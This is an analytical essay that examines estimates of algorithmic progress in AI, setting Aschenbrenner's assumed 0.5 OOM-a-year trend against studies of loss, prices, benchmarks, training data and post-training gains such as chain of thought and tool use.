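The compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months by the central estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 1.43 halvings a year, each worth 0.30 orders of magnitude (OOM), efficiency improves by 0.43 OOM a year, or a factor of 2.7. The interval for the yearly rate is 0.25 to 0.80 OOM. Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5 OOM a year is slightly above the central estimate and well inside the interval.

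Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred version had an R² of about 0.91 on this test. It drops E, which they couldn't estimate precisely from their data, though they report that this made no practical difference to the doubling times. Combining the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. So part of the headline figure's precision comes from using one formula. A later review in Epoch AI's newsletter gives an interval for the same study, recalculated on updated data, of 1.5x to 64x a year.

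The study's median estimate of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs is 7.2x, or 0.86 OOM, with an interval from 3.3x to 46x. Aschenbrenner's high case for algorithms is 3 OOMs instead of 2, which allows for another breakthrough of this kind. On these figures, one such breakthrough would supply most of the extra OOM.

### Separating methods from scale

Language models became larger and better designed at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Ho and colleagues estimated this using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. They attribute about 93 per cent of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3 to more parameters and more text, and only 7 per cent to using them better. This supports Aschenbrenner's decision to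 lower his estimate for the past jump because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2.

The estimate becomes more speculative over longer periods. Ho and colleagues extend their trends to estimate that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as using 22,000 times more compute. If the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months, the gain over those nine years would be only about 7,000x, so the larger figure implies a somewhat faster rate. They don't observe a gain of even 10,000x in their data, probably because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for the comparison. They also warn that some methods help more at larger scales, which their formula doesn't account for.

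The formula treats all models published on the same date as equally well made. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this biases the estimate of progress in methods if the quality of a laboratory's methods affects how much compute it uses. If the most skilful laboratories also train on the largest clusters, the regression attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute, and the estimate comes out too low. If skilful laboratories instead use less compute, the regression underestimates the effect of compute, and the estimate comes out too high.

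The Epoch AI review, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A ninth of 0.43 OOM a year is about 0.05, or 12 per cent a year. That figure shows how wrong the method could be in a bad case and is not a corrected rate.

### What prices show

Aschenbrenner also cites the falling price of using models as evidence of algorithmic efficiency. He compares the original GPT-4 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024 that nearly matched its quality at a small fraction of the price, and points to the falling cost of reaching a given score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. He grants that cheaper use may not mean cheaper training.

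Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured such falls across many models. They took the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price available, at dates from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

with the score expressed as log-odds, so that β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a constant score. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. On a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics contest, it fell by a factor of 11.7.

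Competition and better chips account for some of the fall in price. Any company can host an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, so sellers have little room for a markup. For these models alone, the GPQA price fell 4.6x a year. The hardware for a given amount of computing also gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4. Removing that factor leaves a fall of 3.2x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

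This is about 0.5 OOM a year, in line with both Aschenbrenner's trend and the estimate from pre-training. But the agreement depends on counting only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues include all open-weight models, the GPQA price falls by only 1.2x a year, more slowly than the cost of hardware. Adjusted for hardware, the figure is 0.85x, which would mean a slight loss from changes in methods. Its interval, 0.4x to 1.7x, includes a modest gain but excludes 3x.

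A model can also become cheaper to run because its developer used more compute to train it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that developers can save about 1 OOM of inference compute by using 1 to 2 OOMs more training compute. A developer that did this without improving its methods would cut its running costs tenfold. Counting that as a gain in training efficiency would be a mistake, because training would take ten to a hundred times as much compute to reach the same capability.

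Distillation has a similar effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, argues that distillation is the main reason for the 3x annual fall in prices. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which can then reach scores that used to require a large model.

Tadepalli takes a more favourable view and treats the price and pre-training estimates as agreeing. He pools four estimates, giving half the weight to prices and splitting the rest equally between language pre-training, ImageNet and a much lower estimate that excludes gains that depend on scale. This gives about 2.5x a year, or 0.4 OOM, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. The summary is reasonable if the four estimates measure roughly the same thing. But Aschenbrenner's tally concerns the compute needed for training, so the price evidence deserves much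 less than half the weight there.

### Higher estimates from newer models

Several researchers have since measured progress by benchmark scores instead of loss, and their estimates are usually higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. They then assumed that within a family of models built in the same way, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

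C = k × ln(F) + b

In the equation C = k ln(F) + b, C is ability, F is training compute, k is how much ability rises with the log of compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimates from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four sizes in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

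Small changes in k have a large effect on the saving because k is in the exponent. With the LLaMA 2 value of 0.20, the saving is about 4x a year, and with the LLaMA 3.1 value of 0.12, it is about 20x. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1x to 50x. The researchers don't know why the LLaMA 3.1 result is so different, and they trust it less. An estimate based on twelve models from one company is limited evidence, but it suggests that 3x might be too low for recent years.

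The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with the least training compute, and fits a trend line to them. It estimates that the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

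MIRI's estimate differs from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues partly because it includes post-training, which the study left out, and covers the rise of reasoning models. These models generate long reasoning before answering, so some of their ability comes from inference compute, which isn't counted as training compute. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make them look more efficient than they are in other uses.

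The method is also very sensitive to individual models. In an extreme case from the Epoch AI review, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and, by the reviewer's figures, used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month compounds to 5¹², or more than 200 million times a year. That figure is implausible, but the same noise affects every trend line fitted to only a few points.

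Epoch's reviewer guesses that training, including post-training, becomes about 10x more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x, though he says his answer might change from one day to the next. One of his checks, which compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with earlier GPT models, implies lower gains of 2x to 5x a year. The model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions.

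Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving at about 4x a year. He can see data that outsiders can't, but it isn't clear what his figure includes. The LessWrong post suggests that some gains may be double-counted. For example, if a company's utilisation drops from 60 to 40 per cent when it buys more chips, and better programming brings it back to 60, an engineer could fairly call that a 1.5x gain from better methods. But utilisation is already part of the formula for physical compute, so an outsider who multiplied physical compute by that gain would count the improvement twice.

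The same post compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model-building project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. In early 2026 nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, whereas OpenAI had spent about $43,000. The post attributes roughly 6x of this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100x, which includes better training text, comes to 2 OOMs in seven years, or 0.29 a year. That is well below most of the benchmark estimates, though few developers now have any reason to pursue GPT-2's level of ability.

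### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI's title refers to "catch-up" progress, the rate at which new methods reduce the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on progress at the frontier, meaning how much new methods will improve the leading laboratories' best models, given the compute those laboratories will have in 2027.

In the simplest case, the two rates are the same. If a new method cuts the compute every model needs by a factor of ten, a follower can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, and a leader that uses as much compute as before gets a model that would previously have needed ten times as much.

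Distillation breaks this link. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. By the catch-up measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But somebody had to train BERT first, and the method did not help produce a model better than BERT. As Epoch AI's reviewer notes, a laboratory whose largest run is 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match that model with less compute, but this doesn't let it reach a new level of ability with another 10²⁵ FLOP. Followers can also learn from a leader's published methods and outputs, while the leader has to find the next improvement itself.

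Prices show the same split. The price of achieving a fixed score fell 5x to 10x a year, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3x to 18x a year.

The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues comes closest to measuring the frontier. It excludes distilled models and follows those that were the best of their time. These models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and the researchers attribute about 0.3 of that to better methods and the rest to more compute. Aschenbrenner also assumes a roughly even split for the years after GPT-4. The researchers estimate an efficiency gain of 6x a year for these models, and 9x a year when they instead follow the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not those were the most capable overall.

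Even this evidence is indirect. Measuring frontier progress properly would require training a very large model with old methods and comparing it with a new one. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how good a GPT-4 built with 2022 techniques and ten times the compute would have been, and no company has much reason to train such a model.

### Four years at each rate

The table converts the main estimates into OOMs and extends each over four years, as Aschenbrenner does with his trend.

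| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | OOMs per year | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Matching AlexNet | 1.7x | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | ImageNet performance | 2.5x | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language-model loss | 2.7x (1.8x–6.3x) | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Pool of four estimates | 2.5x (1.5x–7.5x) | 0.40 | 1.6 |
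| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Inference prices, adjusted | about 3x | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Assumed trend | 3.2x | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark ability | 6x (1x–50x) | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI's reviewer | Best guess, with post-training | 10x (2x–50x) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up | 16x–60x | 1.2–1.8 | 4.8–7.1 |

Four years of progress at the 2024 study's rate would cut the compute needed to match GPT-4 from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4 × 10²³, slightly more than GPT-3 used. After four years at 10x a year, matching GPT-4 would take about as much compute as GPT-2 used. At 60x a year, it would take less than a thousandth of GPT-2's compute, so MIRI's upper figure can hardly hold for years, even as a rate for matching existing models.

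Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM a year is close to the older estimates and below most of the newer ones. If the newer estimates are right about the frontier, his forecast of algorithmic progress by the end of 2027 is too low. At 10x a year, better methods alone would provide nearly all of the 5 OOMs.

Faster improvement in methods raises his projected total more than it strengthens his comparison, because the faster rate may also apply to the past. If methods improve by 0.43 OOM a year throughout, and physical compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year after GPT-4, then effective compute rose by 5.8 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and will rise by 4.5 more by the end of 2027. If methods improve by 1 OOM a year throughout, the figures are 8.1 and 7.2. The next jump is larger than at the slower rate, but still smaller than the GPT-2 to GPT-4 jump it is supposed to match. It would be the larger of the two only if methods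 have improved considerably faster since GPT-4 than before it. Epoch's reviewer thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, but he is unsure how fast it was before.

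## Whether compute and algorithms can be combined in one number

Adding the OOMs from better methods to the OOMs from hardware gives the right total only under three conditions. Each method has to cut compute by the same factor at every scale, so that a change that halves the compute for a small model also halves it for the largest. Separate improvements have to multiply, so that a 2x gain and a 3x gain together make 6x. And the pace of improvement in methods can't depend on how fast compute grows, since otherwise some of the growth credited to algorithms comes from hardware.

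Ho and colleagues relied on these assumptions in 2024, when they estimated that better methods had improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace this gain to its sources by training old and new designs side by side. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one needs only C / f(C). Aschenbrenner's ledger works if f(C) is the same for every C. This is nearly true for most of the changes they tested, but not for the most important one.

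### Small gains that overlap

Their first experiments used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one part at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single improvement cut the compute needed by as much as a factor of 2. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut it by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) cut it by 1.67, and a newer way of marking each token's position by 1.44.

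Then they put four old parts back at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that this old-style model should need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time while updating a running memory. Here multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7x (1.3 OOMs), but they measured 7.9x (0.9 OOMs).

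Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a design work best together, so an old part does more harm in a new model than in the model it came from. Testing parts one at a time would then exaggerate what each contributed. The size of the effect depends on how they measure it, though. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the 1.33x to 2.7x, which removes most of the shortfall, and lowers the 7.9x to 5.9x.

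Because the gains from individual techniques overlap, multiplying the published figures overstates their combined effect. This matters less for Aschenbrenner, because the trend he extends comes from comparing whole models, so the measured gain already reflects any overlap.

Including rough figures from other studies for mixture of experts (2x), better data (3x) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6x) brings the total for small models to about 76x. The 22,000x figure is still 290 times larger.

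### A gain that grows with scale

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They fitted the results to

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. A higher α means that reducible loss falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the old-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

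A Transformer with compute C reaches the same loss as an LSTM with compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves gives 77x at 2017 compute levels and several hundred times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team takes as the level for 2023.

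The other change that depends on scale is DeepMind's Chinchilla correction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had recommended spending most extra compute on bigger models, but Chinchilla showed that parameters and training text should grow together. The older rule wastes more compute as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, and their formula gives a factor of about 60 at GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

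Those figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, which the team admits is unclear for many models. OpenAI didn't fully follow it with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters instead of the roughly 500 billion the rule would have called for. By the same equations, GPT-3's actual mix of parameters and text used only about 3 times as much compute as necessary.

Put together, the pieces explain much of the earlier estimate:

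| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels | OOMs | Share of the OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 2.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 0.6 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6x | 0.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.5 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain in OOMs. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. Better data, better tokenizers, methods the team didn't test or an error in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

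That error could be large, because the largest models in the experiments used around 10¹⁷ FLOP and the curves have to hold for another five OOMs. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still fit the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The first version of the paper gave 6,930x. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

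The finding that the slopes differ is much more reliable than the 352x figure, because the gap widens within the experiments themselves. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the extrapolation heroic and doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. But he accepts that some of the gains he had attributed to new ideas probably came from scaling up a few old ones.

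### The same models, two rates of progress

If a method's advantage over older ones grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare it against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who build a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and change only the compute, which rises about fourfold each time. Compared with an LSTM, these models become about 63 per cent more efficient every year. At that rate, a 1,000x advantage grows to 7,000x in four years, an increase of 0.85 OOMs in apparent algorithmic progress.

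The same models can also be compared with a dense Transformer, in which every token passes through all the parameters. The team assumes that mixture of experts saves 2x in compute at any scale. The advantage is therefore 2x in both the first year and the last, so progress by this comparison is zero.

Both calculations are correct, since an LSTM would need that much more compute. But GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the Transformer is the relevant baseline for Aschenbrenner's argument. Without the switch from LSTMs, the 3,360x shrinks to about 9.5x, or 1 OOM between 2017 and 2023. That is 0.16 OOMs a year, a third of the trend he extends to 2027, although it excludes gains from better data. The 1 OOM total also happens to match the low end of his range for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

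Steven Byrnes reaches a similar figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to less than 10x, or about 30 per cent a year. He starts from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues and adds an allowance for what they missed, so his estimate isn't independent of theirs. One commenter thought the allowance too small, since the team had tested six changes and the field has produced more than forty. A newer optimiser called Muon may be worth 2x on its own. A member of the team replied that the paper was meant to explain progress up to 2023, and that Muon and several of the other methods fall outside that period.

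Even mixture of experts may not give the constant 2x gain that the example assumes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grew with compute. The zero in the example would then become positive, but only if compute kept growing every year.

### What a slowdown in compute would cost

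Forethought, a research organisation, used an earlier version of the reconstruction to estimate how much methods could have improved without bigger training runs. With compute growing as it did, efficiency improved 21,400x between 2017 and 2025, or 0.54 OOMs a year, very close to Aschenbrenner's trend. If every model had used 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155x, or 0.27 OOMs a year. Nearly all of that gain would still have come from replacing LSTMs.

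Aschenbrenner adds 0.5 OOM a year from compute to 0.5 OOM a year from algorithms to get 1 OOM a year of growth in effective compute. If compute stopped growing, simple addition would leave 0.5 OOM a year. But if half the trend in algorithms depended on growing compute, algorithmic progress would slow too, and only about 0.25 OOM a year would remain. Growth in effective compute would then fall by three-quarters instead of half.

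The dependence also affects his range of 3–6 OOMs. If compute and algorithmic efficiency grew independently, both would rarely grow slowly at the same time. But if slow growth in compute also slows efficiency gains, and fast growth speeds them up, both ends of the range become more likely.

Compute and algorithms are also linked because researchers need compute to find better methods. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to discover and check. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM is modest in a tiny model, so a lab with little compute might have overlooked it. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

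One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold each year. Forethought concludes that if much of that fall requires larger runs, the cap would remain effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Forethought also says progress could be faster, since larger runs may reveal useful methods that nobody could have noticed before. The past rate may therefore be a poor guide to future progress, which could be slower or faster.

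But recent progress doesn't fit the scale explanation especially well. In February 2026, Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely reason.

### How much of the progress is data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress", and that much of it comes from better training data. His best example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite what he describes as a practically identical design and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

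Beren compares this to a child drilled for an exam since birth, who will do much better than an equally gifted child who has never seen anything like the questions. If he is right, some of the measured gain in efficiency applies mainly to the skills that developers chose to teach, and effective compute is a worse guide to other skills. He presents this as a judgement from experience and suggests testing it by training models with recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more.

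Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained small models on the combinations. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of the open model OLMo-2. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to, and end with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of pages that a trained classifier picked out as useful. Loss on different datasets isn't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

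At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Patel and Han also found that a model that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. They conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent.

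The compute savings from recipe and data don't multiply, though. Gains of 12x and 3.7x would multiply to 44x, but when Patel and Han changed recipe and data together, they measured 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Scores can add up even when savings don't multiply, because the two are equivalent only if an extra OOM of compute adds the same number of points under every recipe and dataset. The combined rate is 0.2 OOMs a year, less than half of Aschenbrenner's.

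The study gives several reasons why the frontier may look different. A small model has little spare capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can tolerate more low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times over. Better training recipes may also matter more in large runs. Many of the changes since 2019 stop large runs from breaking down or make them affordable, and a small experiment doesn't measure those benefits. These points suggest that the ratio of 12 to 3.7 is too favourable to data for the largest models. But the study also leaves out synthetic data and material written by experts, on which the laboratories spend heavily.

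The measurements are also noisy. Patel and Han ran each of the 49 combinations in their main comparison only once and tuned little besides the learning rate. One newer dataset, the Pile, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, papers and computer code helped little on these benchmarks. A test of coding ability might have ranked the datasets differently.

Adding this 12x to the 3,360x from the other reconstruction would be a mistake. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset and measured loss, so their results exclude any gains from better data. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict a few fixed texts, and Byrnes points out that better training data improves performance on this test only slightly. Scale-dependent methods are therefore a good candidate for explaining past progress in loss, and better data is a good candidate for explaining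 progress on benchmarks. This may also partly explain why efficiency estimates based on benchmarks are higher.

Byrnes's post breaks the leftover category down further. Besides the core algorithm and data, the category includes methods that reduce the compute needed for long inputs, tuning for particular hardware, and changes such as training on human ratings, which have no obvious efficiency figure. The gains from these sources needn't grow at the same rate, or keep growing. Those from hardware tuning are limited, for example, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. For nanochat, a cheap modern match for GPT-2, Byrnes splits the 100x saving that hardware prices don't explain into 8x from data, 5x from the core algorithm and 2.5x from tuning. These figures are guesses, and he says he has never trained a language model.

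Outsiders often can't tell whether a model improved because of better data or better methods. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two openly documented models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The commenter took this as a sign of unpublished techniques. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books to train on, and neither could settle the question. Data and methods also overlap when researchers train a classifier to choose the text, as they did for UltraFineWeb, because a better algorithm then produces the better data.

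A 10x saving adds the same amount to Aschenbrenner's total whether it came from data or from a new design. But the source of the saving matters for the forecast, because filtering draws on a limited stock of text and developers could make the Chinchilla correction only once.

### Is the OOM too loose a unit?

Some critics of Situational Awareness entirely reject its practice of counting progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Aschenbrenner counts OOMs of compute, better methods and unhobbling, and they complain that he sometimes seems to mean OOMs of ability as well. This leaves readers unsure what is growing, and the critics suspect that he uses the unit only to make his story look like measurement.

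Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that anyone can count floating-point operations and that algorithmic efficiency also has a definition. Unhobbling is hard to measure, but they argue that it could in principle be expressed as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

The critics are wrong about physical compute, which has a clear meaning even though the numbers are uncertain. They are largely right about unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner leaves out of his totals. They are partly right about algorithmic efficiency. An experiment could test a claim of "two OOMs of algorithmic progress" only if the claim specified the method used for comparison, the scale, and whether progress is judged by loss or by a particular benchmark. Without those details, two careful people can look at the same models and one can report progress of 63 per cent a year while the other reports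 none.

A rough total can still be useful, just as price indices are useful to economists even though they depend on the choice of base year and shopping basket. Ho considered most of these problems and still thought that the compute needed for a given capability probably falls severalfold each year, because different kinds of evidence supported that conclusion.

Economists often deal with the base-year problem by comparing each year only with the one before and linking the results. Researchers could do the same here, testing each year's methods against the previous year's at that year's compute levels. The switch to Transformers would then count once, as a gain of roughly 77x in 2017, and years when developers only bought more chips would add nothing to the figure for algorithms.

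## Gains from post-training, tools and thinking time

Aschenbrenner does not count unhobbling, such as step-by-step reasoning and tools, in effective compute because its value is hard to state in the same units. A training run ten times larger makes a model somewhat better at almost everything, while a calculator makes it far better at arithmetic but no better at translation. If unhobbling has mattered as much as he guesses, his totals leave out a large share of the progress both before and after GPT-4.

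### The evidence

His best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to do what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's outputs. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the sample answers, which covered about 13,000 prompts, and trained a second model to predict the rankings. It then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers the second model rated highly.

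The contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the tuned one 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. But tuning also made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the team mixed ordinary pre-training text into the tuning. The small model had become much better at following instructions, but that doesn't mean it had the knowledge of a model a hundred times its size.

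Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM model eight examples of problems with the reasoning written out. PaLM then set a record on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Aschenbrenner estimates that the technique is equivalent to a more than 10x increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning.

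The evidence closest to his forecast comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models carry out tasks on their own. According to Situational Awareness, the GPT-4 base model completed 5 per cent of METR's agent tasks. With the post-training it had at release, GPT-4 completed 20 per cent, and with better post-training, tools and agent software it reached nearly 40 per cent by mid-2024. Since the base model stayed the same, more pre-training can't explain the rise. But the figures don't show how much each change contributed, or how much larger a base model would need to be to do as well.

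Aschenbrenner bases his figure in units of compute on a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They used published results to calculate compute-equivalent gains for more than a dozen techniques. Most techniques gave gains of more than 5x on the benchmarks used to test them, and some gave more than 20x. Aschenbrenner reports these gains as 5–30x on many benchmarks.

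### Turning a gain into compute

If a model trained with compute C matches, once enhanced, a plain model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. It beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to at least a 20x increase in training compute. Toolformer gained nothing on translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

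Other techniques vary just as much from task to task:

| Technique | Largest gain | Gain on other tasks | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26x on a set of language tests | about 2x on two others | 5–50x |
| Chain of thought | over 67x on a letter puzzle | about 9x on some mathematics tests, less on others | up to 10x |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | over 67x on hard mathematics | about 5x on easier science and mathematics | unchanged |
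| InstructGPT | over 3,900x on following instructions | none on many standard tests | unchanged |

The 3,900x figure for InstructGPT is the product of the gains from its two stages of tuning, 30x and 130x. Davidson and colleagues call this figure overly optimistic because it is based on the same human preferences that the training aimed to satisfy.

When no published model happens to match the enhanced one, researchers have to extend a curve. If scores rise by b points for each OOM of training compute, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a gain of

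10^(Δ/b)

On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, Davidson and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute adds 15 points. An agent program called LATS added 39 points to an earlier agent's score, so they put its compute-equivalent gain at 10^(39/15), or about 400x. If ten times the compute added only 7.5 points, the same improvement would count as about 160,000x. A huge compute-equivalent gain can mean that a technique is very good or that bigger models barely help on that test. The second explanation is more likely for the survey's highest figure, 1.2 million, which was for fine-tuning plus majority voting on competition mathematics.

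The method can't be applied to many agent tasks. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code however large it is, so no value of C′ exists. Aschenbrenner expects these abilities to turn chatbots into colleagues, which is a good reason for leaving them out of his totals.

The published gains are also biased upwards, because researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique works. The chain-of-thought figures come from PaLM, which was trained on too little text for its size, so scaling it up helped less than it should have and the prompting looked better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain of thought when they used data from newer models.

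We can't assume that the gains from separate techniques multiply. DeepMind added six techniques to its programming model AlphaCode, one after another. Three of the additions lowered the score, but together the six raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, equivalent to the gain from about 6x more compute.

### Thinking time as a substitute for training

Aschenbrenner expects longer thinking to bring the largest gains of any unhobbling. In 2024 a chatbot could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens. To convert tokens into working time, he treats each token as a word of inner monologue and assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

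| Tokens of reasoning | Human equivalent | OOMs above 2024 chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
| Tens of thousands | Half a working day | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 |
| Millions | Several months | 4 |

A million tokens is equivalent to 167 hours, or about a month of work. At GPT-4's launch price of $60 per million, 5 million tokens would have cost only $300, although an agent that keeps rereading its notes costs more. The obstacle was that longer reasoning didn't help, because the models drifted off course or got stuck.

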